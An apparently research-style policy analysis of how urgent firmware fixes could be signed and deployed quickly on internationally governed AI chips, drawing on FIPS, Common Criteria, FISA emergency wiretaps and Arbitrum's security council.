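Reviewers sometimes spend a few weeks on a file that has waited most of a year to reach them. Some of the best figures come from FIPS 140, the American and Canadian scheme for checking cryptographic modules, which are pieces of hardware or software that encrypt data. A private lab tests each module, and then two government agencies, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, check the lab's report. A site that tracks security certificates has dates for two recent modules. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards and the same site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network-card module give these times:

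| Module | Days waiting for a reviewer | Days under review | Days resolving comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 329 | 25 | 23 | 377 |
| Intel | 250 | 50 | 41 | 341 |

Having a reviewer free on the first day would have brought Amazon's certificate forward by almost 11 months, compared with about 12 days from doubling the speed of the review.

The queue was long because few people were working on it. In slides from a testing lab, Lawlor (2025) estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules in September 2025. The programme hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026, but SafeLogic, in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026), expected approval only "before the end of 2026" for a module submitted on 19 May 2026.

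An oversight body's reviewers could be busy with Nvidia's quarterly releases when an urgent patch arrives. A fast track therefore needs either reviewers reserved for urgent patches or a rule that reviewers set ordinary work aside for them. FIPS has separate queues for smaller submissions, including urgent fixes. But NIST's manual gives no target time for urgent fixes, and its public list leaves them out, so outsiders can't tell how quickly they are reviewed.

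### Who declares an emergency

If declaring a patch urgent only moves it to the front of the review queue, a mistaken declaration wastes a weekend of the reviewers' time. If it also reduces the number of signatures the chip requires, a false claim of urgency could let a harmful update through. It seems safer to let the chipmaker or any single signer start an urgent review, and to base the number of required signatures on what the update changes.

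A vote on whether there is an emergency would give a state that benefits from the flaw two chances to block the fix, first in the vote and then by refusing to countersign.

Existing schemes use facts about the flaw as the trigger for an urgent fix. The urgent FIPS route requires a CVE number, which shows that somebody has catalogued the flaw but not that attackers are using it. This requirement is easy to meet, but it is awkward for a secret flaw because the chipmaker wants the fix signed before anyone publishes the details. In the EU's Common Criteria scheme, where labs check security products against an international standard, the trigger is a "confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on the security" of the product. The patch rules, which the European Commission (2025) sets out in an annex, don't specify who has to confirm it.

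CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would be a more objective trigger, though some states might not want an American agency to decide which fixes are urgent. The catalogue can also be late, as it was with the AMI flaw in server controllers, and it would probably miss flaws that help only a chip's owner.

### What an urgent update may change

For the urgent FIPS route, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) requires the lab to confirm that the security changes only correct the catalogued flaw. The vendor can make other changes, such as a new version number, only if the fix requires them. In return, the lab tests only the requirements that the fix affects, plus a reduced set of general tests, and the vendor can ignore most guidance issued since the original approval. Once the new version is approved, the old one usually loses its approval.

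Vendors who want to change more can use another route if they alter less than 30% of the module's security features, counted separately for each category. For example, changing two of ten approved services counts as 20%. These submissions join the ordinary queue.

The parties could agree in advance on a list of things that no fast-track update may change, such as the code that enforces the rules, the signers' public keys and the number of signatures required. This would work better than a cap on the percentage of code changed, because changing one line could remove the chip's training limit. Reviewers could check much of the list by comparing cryptographic fingerprints from before and after the update.

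This limit excludes some of the fixes the agreement needs most. If a flaw is in the code that counts calculations, the chipmaker has to change that code to fix it. Such fixes need their own class, with a quick review but nearly as many signatures as a change to the rules requires.

The EU scheme sorts patches by what they affect. The manufacturer describes its patching procedure when it first applies for a certificate, and the lab checks that the update mechanism works and that changes outside the evaluated part of the product can't affect the security of that part. After that, the manufacturer can apply three kinds of patch under the procedure:

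| What the patch changes | What the manufacturer must do within five working days |
|---|---|
| Functions outside the evaluated part | Report the patch; the certificate stays the same |
| Something minor, of a kind agreed in advance | Send the patch to the lab for review |
| A confirmed flaw with critical effects | Send the patch to the lab for re-evaluation, but it may release the patch in the meantime |

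The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment from December 2025, defined major and minor changes more precisely. It lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which normally requires a new evaluation, but leaves the patch rules as they were. Together, the two texts seem to mean that a fix for a critical flaw gets the fast route, while a fix for a less serious but still exploitable one has to wait for a new evaluation. An oversight body might want to avoid that result, because attackers can combine several moderate flaws.

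The amendment also says that several minor changes can add up to a major one. This would apply to a fast track too, since a chipmaker that releases ten small urgent patches may have changed a lot of code that nobody has reviewed as a whole. One simple solution is to allow only two or three fast-track updates between full reviews.

### Fewer signatures for narrower changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could approve changes to a parameter file that keep its values within a set range. The chip can enforce this by checking that the file contains only known settings and that each value is within its own limits, then looking up how many signatures that type of file needs.

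A chip can't sort changes to code this way, but the chipmaker could divide the firmware into components and set how many signatures each one needs. A component that needs few signatures must not be able to interfere with one that needs more. The GPU System Processor on Nvidia's chips can access everything on the chip, so its firmware would need as many signatures as the most sensitive component it could alter. Requiring fewer signatures for ordinary code would therefore probably have to wait for chips that isolate their components better.

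Smaller quorums make a big difference to speed. Suppose there are five signers and each has the same chance of answering before the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them answer in time is:

| Signatures required | Each signer answers in time 80% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 92% | 99.9% |
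| 5 of 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |

If five signers must all approve a patch, and each independently meets the deadline nine times out of ten, about four patches in ten would be late. Real signers would sometimes do worse, because a public holiday or a diplomatic crisis can delay several at once.

### Signers who can answer at night

Even with signers spread across time zones, a patch can wait many hours for signatures. Suppose three signers in Washington, London and Beijing work from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and a patch arrives at 5 pm in Washington on a Tuesday in winter. Beijing's office opens 3 hours later, London's after 11 hours and Washington's after 16. If two signatures are enough, the patch waits 11 hours. If all three must sign, it waits 16 hours, the same as if they all worked in Washington.

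On a Friday, the same patch would wait 59 hours for two offices to open and 64 hours for all three. That would use up most of CISA's shortest deadline, so weekend cover would help more than adding an office in another time zone.

Round-the-clock cover is fairly expensive if staff have to sit beside the signing key. Filling one post takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If using the key requires two people, each state needs at least nine staff, and five states need at least 45. Staff on call at home would be much cheaper, provided they can reach the key within an hour or so.

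The administrative steps also have to work at weekends. NIST doesn't begin a FIPS review until it has confirmation that the lab has paid its fee. According to Lawlor's slides, when the US government shut down in October 2025, reviewers counted as essential but the staff who handled the fees didn't. An oversight body should probably remove payments and paperwork from the urgent route, and each state could commit to keeping its signers at work during a shutdown.

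### Reviewing while the chipmaker tests

Reviewers can save time by starting before the patch is finished. In the earlier illustration, the chipmaker took 5 days to write a fix. Suppose it spent the last 3 days testing. If reviewers get the source code on day 2, they can do a 2-day review during the tests, and the average exposure falls from 17 days to 15, the same as with no review. With a 30-day review, starting early would save only 3 days and leave the average exposure at 42 days.

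Reviewers should read the drafts but sign only the final file. Each new draft then costs them a comparison with the previous one.

States also need to agree in advance whether reviewers may see the code. Export-control law can prevent a company from sharing technical details abroad, even with an ally. For such cases, FIPS has a procedure in which only NIST staff review the module and the Canadian signature field reads "Not Applicable". A chip that checks for a required number of signatures cannot make this exception, so the chipmaker's government would have to issue export permission for emergency reviews beforehand.

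Ubuntu has a standing exception to its usual update process for Nvidia's drivers, which Nvidia updates about twice a month. According to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*, its engineers file one request for each new version, with the test results attached, instead of a separate report for each bug. They test the driver on the development version of Ubuntu while preparing it for the stable versions. The driver goes through the full set of tests in week 4, reaches a trial channel in week 6 and becomes generally available in week 8. At two updates a month, about four would be in progress at any time.

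The standing agreement saves paperwork and allows some overlap, but the process still takes eight weeks, even though the testers mostly check that drivers install and run properly. The document includes no shorter schedule for urgent security fixes. An oversight body that wrote only a general exception for Nvidia updates could easily end up with a similar process.

Machine-checked proofs might eventually shorten the review. Formal verification uses software to prove that a program has certain properties, such as never writing outside its own memory. If the signers had agreed on the properties in advance, the chipmaker could send a new proof with each patch for the signers to check automatically. In *flexHEG*, a talk about hardware guarantees for AI chips, Dalrymple (2025) argues that a US military research project showed that software without exploitable bugs is possible, but says that verifying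 something like Nvidia's drivers would take a great deal of work. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, so it wouldn't rule out every backdoor.

### Switches approved beforehand

Owners can sometimes avoid a flaw by turning off the affected feature. The signers could review a list of switches for this in advance, such as one that turns off remote management or stops several customers from sharing a GPU. In an emergency, they would only have to approve the use of a switch, which they could do before the chipmaker had written a patch. A single signature might be enough for a switch that owners are free to ignore, as long as it can't turn off the rules.

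FIPS allows this kind of measure to a limited extent. An old version of a module can keep its approval despite a known flaw if the vendor shows that documented security policies address the flaw.

Switches that work without a restart are also less disruptive than updates. According to Ubuntu, new CUDA workloads can't start after an Nvidia driver update until somebody reboots the machine.

A voluntary switch is useless against flaws that help the chip's owner, because the owner would have no reason to use it. The switch would have to be compulsory, but then a small quorum could do damage, for example by turning off the links between one country's chips. Compulsory switches should therefore need more signatures, expire after a week or two and never affect functions that a data centre can't do without.

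Petrie and Aarne suggest using licences to make updates compulsory, with each licence specifying the oldest firmware version the chip may run. An owner can ignore an update until the current licence runs out. If licences last 90 days and owners renew them on different dates, the average chip still has 45 days left on its licence when a patch comes out. With weekly licences, it has about three and a half days. The states have to choose the licence length before an emergency, because they can't shorten licences that chips already hold.

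Dalrymple wants chips to be able to receive new rules as often as every ten minutes, partly so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Isolated sites could receive them through a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. Delivery would be quick, though people would still need time to decide what to send.

Some flaws have no switch. An owner can't turn off the signature check or the processor that runs the whole chip.

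### When a signer doesn't answer

The code that Petrie and Aarne published counts signatures, so a signer who says nothing has the same effect as one who refuses. The alternative is to treat silence as consent after a deadline. Different people gain from each rule:

| | Silence counts as refusal | Silence counts as consent |
|---|---|---|
| A state that is secretly using the flaw | Can delay the fix by saying nothing | Has to object openly |
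| A chipmaker or government hiding a harmful change | Has to convince enough signers | Can send it on a holiday, or among many other updates |
| An attacker who can knock a signer offline | Can block fixes | Can turn that signer's vote into a yes |
| A state with few reviewers | May block fixes without meaning to | Loses its say unless it answers in time |

The main argument for treating silence as consent is that it makes obstruction visible. States keep their vetoes, but with a 48-hour deadline, a state that is using the flaw must object openly to block the patch. The other states can then ask for its reason and test it.

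However, states that can't afford weekend staff would gradually lose their veto, starting with those that have the fewest experts, so they would have good reason to reject the rule. Richer members could pay for a shared review team, but a state that distrusts them may not want to rely on it.

Silence as consent is also hard to build into a chip. The chip receives messages only through its owner, who could withhold another state's objection to an update the owner wants. The chip would then treat the update as approved. Petrie and Aarne similarly point out that a signature proves a stakeholder signed an update, but proving that it didn't sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

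The states could get around this by giving the oversight body's secretariat a key of its own. When the deadline passes without an objection, the secretariat signs a statement saying so, and the chip counts the statement in place of the missing signature. But whoever controls the secretariat's key could forge everybody's consent, so the chip should accept the statement for only one missing signer, and never for changes to the rules.

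Certification schemes mostly don't cover what can be agreed in advance to speed up urgent fixes. NIST puts a lab's FIPS submission on hold if the lab doesn't answer its comments within 90 days, and after 180 days the submission normally loses its place in the queue. But NIST's reviewers take up a submission only "as resources become available", according to the *Modules In Process List*.

Security certification can tolerate slow reviewers because users can install a patch before the review is finished. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) explains that a patched module loses its validated status, but recommends patching first and validating the new version afterwards. The EU scheme also allows critical patches to go out during re-evaluation. A governed chip would reject a patch still under review, unless the states had agreed to let the chipmaker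 sign alone temporarily.

Without such an arrangement, chips would need a fallback for when the signers can't agree. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal version of the rules that slows the chip down but that nobody can revoke. It would prevent a deadlock from shutting down data centres, but if someone found a flaw in the fallback itself, the states couldn't fix it without the users' cooperation.

### What lighter checks cost

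A fast track usually means a less thorough review, and it can save less time than expected. To shorten its queue, the FIPS programme introduced interim certificates, relying more on the labs and checking less itself. These certificates lasted two years instead of five. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the testing lab atsec, described the result as "reduced assurance" but reported that the queue had much improved. About a year later, Lawlor wrote in a slide presentation that the 2024 measures hadn't significantly reduced waiting times.

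The short life of the certificates is worth copying. An oversight body could give every fast-track release an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, and require reviewers to complete the full review by then. They would need to finish well before that date, or owners would lose a working patch because the reviewers were late.

Urgent fixes are also more likely to contain mistakes, as with Huawei's broadband fix and Nvidia's log-file hotfix. The states could agree that fast-track updates don't raise the chip's stored minimum version until the full review is complete. Owners could then go back to the old firmware if the patch broke something.

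However, they could also go back to the flawed version. That is fine when the flaw hurts the owner, who has no reason to want it back. When the flaw helps the owner, the update has to raise the minimum allowed version at once, so these patches need more careful testing before release.

Owners could further reduce the risk from a faulty patch by installing it on 1% of their chips and waiting a day before updating the rest. This leaves the other 99% exposed for an extra day, which seems reasonable when a faulty update could stop an entire data centre.

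### Three classes of update

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these parts could fit together. This example has five signers, and every update also needs the chipmaker's signature.

| Class of update | Signatures required | Time limit | If a signer doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary switch from the approved list | 1 of 5 | 4 hours | Counts as refusal, but any other signer can approve |
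| Fix that can't affect the rule-enforcing code | 3 of 5 | 48 hours | The secretariat can stand in for one silent signer |
| Fix to the rule-enforcing code | 4 of 5 | 7 days | Counts as refusal |

Changes to the rules themselves, the list of signers or the number of signatures would stay outside the fast track.

If each signer meets the deadline 90% of the time, the first two classes almost always get enough signatures, and the third gets them 92% of the time. The secretariat's help raises the second class's chance only from 99.1% to 99.95%. It also makes an attack easier, because an attacker who fooled two signers would need only a third to be absent. With signers this reliable, the states might do better without it. If each signer met the deadline only 80% of the time, the secretariat would help more, raising the second class's chance from 94% to 99.3%.

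With the earlier figures of 5 days to write a fix and 20 to install it, the average chip would be exposed for 17 days in the second class and 22 in the third, compared with 45 days under a 30-day review. Reviewing the fix while the chipmaker tests it would shorten both periods slightly. If a switch existed for the flaw, it could protect owners within hours.

These percentages account only for slow signers. A state that benefits from the flaw would refuse on purpose, and in the third class the fix would then fail if just one other state refused or missed the deadline.

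## Could the chipmaker sign alone for a limited time?

Even with a good fast track, states that benefit from a flaw can block the fix by refusing to sign. Vendor-only signing gets around this by letting the chip accept an urgent update with the chipmaker's signature alone. The oversight body reviews the update after its release, and the permission expires unless the body approves the update. This later approval is called ratification.

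Vendor-only signing saves little time compared with a 2-day fast track. In the earlier illustration, it cuts the average chip's exposure from 17 days to 15, so it is mainly useful when too many signers refuse or can't be reached.

### What the chip would check

Nobody seems to have published a full design for vendor-only signing on governed chips. One version would give the chipmaker a second signing key, the emergency key, which it never uses for ordinary releases. The chip could then tell from the signature which rules apply. The states could also cancel the emergency key without disturbing ordinary releases. In rough code:

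```
LIMIT = 14 days

install_emergency(file, signature):
    if signature does not match file and EMERGENCY_KEY: reject
    if file changes any protected part: reject
    if pending is empty: time_left = LIMIT
    if time_left <= 0: reject
    pending = fingerprint(file)
    run file

ratify(statement, signatures):
    if statement.fingerprint != pending: reject
    if number of valid signatures < k: reject
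    pending = empty
    minimum_version = current version

while pending is not empty:
    reduce time_left as time passes
    if time_left <= 0: run fallback
```

Suppose a chip is running release 7 when the chipmaker signs release 8 with the emergency key and sends the source code to the oversight body. The chip checks the signature, confirms that release 8 doesn't change the protected parts, which are off limits to all fast-track updates, and then runs it and starts a 14-day countdown. On day 3, the chipmaker finds a mistake and issues release 9. The chip accepts it but doesn't reset the countdown, which has 11 days left, so the chipmaker can't gain time by issuing more releases. On day 9, the oversight body approves release 9 by signing a short statement that contains the release's fingerprint. The owner loads the statement without reinstalling the release, and the chip stops the countdown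 and raises its minimum version to 9.

If the countdown reaches zero, the chip rejects all further emergency releases until the signers ratify the pending one or the owner installs an ordinary countersigned release. This prevents endless renewals, but if attackers found a second flaw at that point, the chip could not accept an emergency release to fix it.

The chipmaker can't use this route to fix flaws in the rule-enforcing code, because that code is protected. This seems necessary because a chipmaker that could change that code on its own could also switch off the rules for 14 days. Such fixes would still have to go through the slower class of fast track, which requires nearly all the signatures.

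The countdown is reliable only if the new firmware cannot change it. On Nvidia's chips, the GPU System Processor can access everything, so an emergency release for that processor could reset its own countdown. Running the countdown on a separate guarantee processor would prevent this. Designers could instead put the check in unchangeable start-up code, but that code runs only when the chip restarts, so an expired release might keep running for weeks during a training run.

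### Measuring time on a chip the owner controls

The chip could measure the 14 days with a secure clock, operating licences or a usage counter.

A clock is the simplest way to enforce the time limit at isolated sites, because the chip can compare the date with an end date in the patch file without contacting anyone. Aarne and Petrie assume an onboard clock for their expiry scheme. But a clock needs a battery to keep time while the chip is unplugged. If the battery dies, the chip must either stop running until someone sends it a signed date, which hurts honest owners, or accept the date from the host computer, which the owner controls.

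The operating licences that Petrie and Aarne propose already set a minimum firmware version. Vendor-only signing would also need a list of refused releases, because a minimum can't block the newest version while allowing older ones. Staff can carry licences into an isolated site by hand, but owners might save them up. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, therefore suggests that chips provide signed proof that they have used their old licences before they receive more. He also describes a variant in which the chip creates a request containing a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs it. This makes saved licences useless, but the request has to leave the building, which a data diode wouldn't allow.

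Licences also need a clock or counter so that they expire. Petrie's design counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can do. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or a little under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. But an idle chip uses little or none of its allowance. If cycles add up only while the chip is working, a 14-day permission would last 140 days on a chip that works one day in ten. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to catch owners who do this on purpose.

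Restarts are also a problem for a counter. In Petrie's design, the chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off, because saving the allowance would require memory that the owner can't alter. An emergency patch would then expire at the first restart. Giving the chip a fresh allowance each time would be worse, since the owner could extend the patch indefinitely by restarting the chip. The chip could record how much of the allowance it has used in fuses, which can't be reset, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit a day, 100 bits would cover seven 14-day emergencies.

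| Method | Chip with no outside connection | Chip that is idle or switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Secure clock | Works, using a date in the file | Keeps time until the battery dies |
| Operating licence | Works if staff bring licences in | Owner may save licences for later |
| Usage counter | Works | Countdown slows or stops, so the permission lasts too long |

An end date also handles refused releases better than a counter. The emergency signature on a refused release stays valid, so an owner who skipped the release could install it a year later, and a counter would then allow it to run for 14 days. If the file contained an end date, the chip would reject it. A clock therefore seems the best choice, perhaps with licences as a backup for chips whose batteries have died.

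### Approved, refused or undecided

If the oversight body approves the release, owners who already have it load the statement, and the others install a fully signed release as usual.

Refusal is much harder to handle. If owners install release 8 at a steady rate over 20 days and the reviewers reject it after 10, half the chips are already running it. Going back to release 7 would reopen the original hole, which more attackers may know about because they can compare the two releases. If the emergency release had raised the minimum version, anti-rollback protection would block the return. The code above raises the minimum only on ratification, so owners can go back to release 7, but so can an intruder with administrator rights who wants to exploit the hole.

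The chips could instead stop working until the chipmaker has a replacement, which would take at least a week if it needs 5 days to write and 2 to review. This would penalize owners who installed the patch promptly, since chips without it would keep running. Owners who expect this might wait for ratification before installing patches, which would bring back the delay that vendor-only signing is meant to avoid. A quick decision would limit the damage, because at the same rate of installation a refusal would affect 10% of chips after 2 days, 35% after 7 days, and all of them after 20 days or more.

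The right response probably depends on why the reviewers refused to countersign. If the patch is clumsy or includes unrelated changes, the chips could keep running it for another week or two while the chipmaker writes a better one. If the reviewers suspect a backdoor, owners will disagree about which risk is worse. An American company might prefer a suspected American backdoor to a flaw that criminals are using, while a Chinese company might prefer the flaw. Because these flaws mostly hurt the owner, the oversight body could publish its reasons and let each owner choose whether to run the patch until the replacement arrives.

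The signers may also fail to decide before the deadline. If the release then becomes permanent, the chipmaker can keep it in place by stalling, for example by sending the reviewers its source code late. But states that benefit from the flaw can remove the fix by doing nothing if the release lapses instead. A compromise is to let a smaller number of signers extend the deadline without making the release permanent.

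### Extending old firmware

Aarne and Petrie's scheme allows extensions, but they apply to firmware that all the approvers have already signed. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months, and the chip locks down if the owner hasn't installed a newer one by then. This forces owners to keep up with the rules, but failed negotiations could shut down every governed chip. A state that had found a way round the controls on its own chips could cause this deliberately, by refusing to sign anything until its rivals' chips locked down. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current version.

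The extension lets a majority of approvers prevent a shutdown, but not fix an exploited flaw. Suppose there are five approvers and updates last 90 days. Attackers start using a flaw in the current version on day 60, and the chipmaker finishes a fix on day 65. Four approvers sign it and one refuses, so the chips reject it. On day 90, the other four can let the chips lock down or extend the flawed version to day 180. With the extension, attackers have 120 days to use the flaw instead of 30.

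One remedy is to let the same majority approve a temporary fix. The objection is that an extension only prolongs code that every approver has accepted, while a fix introduces new code that one of them has rejected. Vendor-only signing has the same problem, but the protected parts and the deadline limit what the new code can do. So it seems reasonable to let a majority extend an emergency release too, perhaps for 30 days at a time. No single state could then end the release by staying silent, and making it permanent would still take the usual number of signatures.

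A low threshold for extensions creates another loophole. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that publicly agrees to a stricter update but secretly signs an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that a newer update exists. A state could use the same trick to preserve a flaw it finds useful.

Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, none of them complete. Extensions could require more signatures, but with three approvers and a threshold of two, any two could block an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could report their firmware version, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Finally, each approver could keep its key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to further research.

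### Falling back to fixed rules

When its firmware expires, the chip could switch to the minimal, irrevocable rules mentioned earlier instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare these baseline rules to a bill of rights, because they would always allow sufficiently small computations whatever the approvers decided. Expiry would then be less disastrous, and extensions might be unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie expect the rules to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.

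Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody can patch such a fallback without the users' cooperation, which is a serious drawback when a flaw is being exploited. The fallback could be among the oldest code on the chip, so it may contain flaws that later releases have fixed. An owner who wanted to exploit one of them would only have to let the current firmware expire. An outside attacker might try to make the firmware on somebody else's chips expire, for example by blocking updates.

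Keeping the fallback tiny would reduce the risk. At the extreme, it could only check signatures and accept new firmware. That would leave very little code to attack, but it would amount to a lockdown. Making the fallback more useful to owners would add code that can't be patched.

### Wiretaps before the warrant

American surveillance law has a procedure for acting first and asking for approval later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires a court order before the government can wiretap suspected foreign agents in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the Attorney General authorise a wiretap without one in an emergency, if there isn't time to get an order first and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General has to inform a judge at the time of the authorisation and apply for an order within 7 days.

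Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses to issue one, or after 7 days, whichever comes first. If no order follows, the government can't use the information as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. It also can't use or disclose information about Americans without their consent, unless the information suggests a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves.

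The emergency procedure changes when the judge reviews the case but not what the government has to show. Vendor-only signing could likewise hold emergency releases to the same standard as ordinary ones, require the vendor to notify the reviewer immediately, and end the permission if nobody decides.

However, a judge can refuse more easily than an oversight body can, because ending a wiretap mostly returns everyone to where they were before, while withdrawing a patch reopens a security hole. The ban on using the information also means that a refusal penalizes the government. A similar penalty for chips should fall on the chipmaker rather than on the owners who trusted it. For example, the chipmaker could lose its emergency key for a year if the reviewers found it had abused the key.

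The emergency period has also grown. The original law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply for a court order. Emergency periods can follow one another. If a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad turns out to have entered the United States, the head of an intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours when stopping would threaten someone's life or safety, and then ask the Attorney General for an emergency authorisation. The surveillance could therefore last about ten days without a court order. On a governed chip, all emergency releases would share a single countdown, which would prevent such extensions.

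### Emergency upgrades on Arbitrum

Some blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, also have an emergency route for changing their software. Arbitrum's networks process transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and record the results on Ethereum. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token vote on upgrades through an organisation called the ArbitrumDAO. According to *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, an ordinary upgrade typically takes at least 42 days from the first poll to execution.

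In a security emergency, Arbitrum's elected 12-person Security Council can upgrade the software with no delay if 9 members sign. Routine upgrades by the council also need 9 signatures, but they go through waiting periods before taking effect. The auditing firm ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP* report describes an amendment that raised the routine threshold from 7 signatures to 9. So the emergency route has never needed fewer signatures than the routine one. Arbitrum's constitution also says that no organisation should have more than 3 of the 12 seats, since 4 members can block a decision.

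Four emergency actions show how long the council takes:

| Date | What the council did | Time from notice to execution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Upgraded the software to fix two flaws that could have halted the networks | 7 days |
| October 2025 | Changed one setting | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| April 2026 | Froze cryptocurrency taken in a theft | Not given in its report |
| May 2026 | Blocked one kind of message | 2 days 18 hours |

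The signatures took little of that time. In the October case, 11 of the 12 members were available, and Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) shows that they carried out the change 42 minutes after receiving it. They checked it themselves instead of asking for an outside audit because it altered a single number.

The 2024 upgrade was a larger piece of software. According to Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024), members received the source code and an audit on 21 September and had enough signatures by the next evening. They then waited until the 25th so that the people running the network's computers could install compatible software. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Stylus Emergency Fixes* (2024) dates the start of the audit to 6 September, 12 days before the council heard about the problem, so the seven days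 don't include most of the outside review.

Because of a flaw in Arbitrum's approval system, anyone could have sent a message that would have stopped the ArbitrumDAO from carrying out its own upgrades. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that in May 2026, as a temporary measure, the council added one check to reject that message and left the full repair to a later regular upgrade. Governed chips could have a similar flaw in the code that counts signatures. The ordinary route might then be unable to deliver the fix, so the emergency check should share as little code as possible with that route.

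Arbitrum's emergency upgrades, though, stay in force without token holders' approval. The council must publish a report explaining what it did, and token holders can vote to reduce its powers. This arrangement is closer to a small quorum with full authority than to a temporary permission.

The April 2026 freeze is the exception, because it left a decision to others. After a theft from a project called KelpDAO, the council replaced part of the network's code with a version that could act on behalf of any user, moved 30,765 ETH out of the thief's control, and restored the original code, all in one step. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that releasing the money would need a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. In the replies, several people praised the result but asked for published criteria and limits on the power, and one asked for end dates.

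The later decision was much slower than the freeze. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96% of votes favoured releasing the money, but that a 1 May court order had barred the ArbitrumDAO from moving it. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves 70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order* reported that the remaining steps would take another 35 days. After a new court order, Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026) changed the plan on 11 May so that a company called Aave LLC would hold the money while the court deliberated. An oversight body could face the same problem if a national court ordered a chipmaker to keep or withdraw an emergency patch during the review.

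Another blockchain organisation, ENS DAO, gives its council much less power. ENS DAO's *Security Council* says that the council can act only in emergencies and can't propose or amend anything, so in effect it can only cancel decisions. After two years, anyone can remove the council's role. This kind of time limit is easy to enforce on a blockchain, where all the computers agree on the time and the owner of one machine can't turn back the clock. A chip in a private data centre has no such shared record of the time.

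### A small group from rival states

The chipmaker could sign together with a few on-call officers instead of alone, an idea drawn from Arbitrum's council. Suppose three rival states or blocs each appoint one officer, and the chip accepts an emergency release with the chipmaker's signature and those of any two officers. The chipmaker's government couldn't force an update through by pressuring the company and its own officer, and no single state could block one. Two of three is the smallest quorum with both properties.

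If each officer answers within a few hours 90% of the time, at least two of the three will do so about 97% of the time. If one state always refuses, the chance falls to 81%, because both of the others must then answer. Requiring only one officer would raise these figures to 99.9% and 99%, but the chipmaker's government could then approve updates without any other state.

If the group were as fast as Arbitrum's council was in October 2025, it would add about two hours to the average exposure of 15 days. In two hours, the officers could do only the quickest checks, such as comparing fingerprints, so the release would still need an end date and a full review.

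States may find it hard to give their officers enough independence. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks council members to spread across time zones, be reachable in emergencies and take part in drills, and states could ask the same of their officers. But the council's members want the network to survive, while a state may want a rival's chips to stay vulnerable. Signing could also take as long as the ordinary process if officers had to call their capitals first. Each state would have to let its officer sign alone whenever a release met the agreed conditions, and trust that officer with a key that rival intelligence services would like to steal.

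The states could combine the two approaches by letting a release stay valid longer when it has more signatures. For example, the chipmaker's signature alone might allow 7 days, two officers' signatures might extend that to 60, and the full quorum could make the release permanent. The chip would only have to count signatures, not check proof that an officer had failed to answer. If the chipmaker finished a fix on a Saturday night, it could release the fix immediately and collect the officers' signatures on Monday. If the states distrust the chipmaker more than they fear a weekend's delay, they could set the first period to zero.

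## Who learns of the flaw before it is fixed?

Officers from rival states can't sensibly approve a patch without looking at it, and a patch shows where the flaw is. If a reviewer compares the old source code with the new and sees that the chipmaker has added a check on message length, the reviewer learns that unpatched chips mishandle long messages. The states most likely to hold countersigning keys also have agencies that break into foreign computers. Until the review ends, every signer knows how to attack chips whose owners can't yet patch them.

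The danger depends partly on whose chips have the flaw. If all the signers' data centres run the same chips, each state has a reason to sign the patch quickly, although it could turn off the affected feature at home and then attack the others. If American data centres run Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones run Huawei's, each side would mostly be revealing flaws to a rival that doesn't share them. Other flaws help a chip's owner. A state that learns during the review of a bug in the code that counts calculations can exploit it on its own chips, and might never have found it otherwise.

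### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has long shared unpublished flaws in its products with security companies around the world through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that they can have protection ready for their customers. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*, quoting The Register, reports that partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly patch day.

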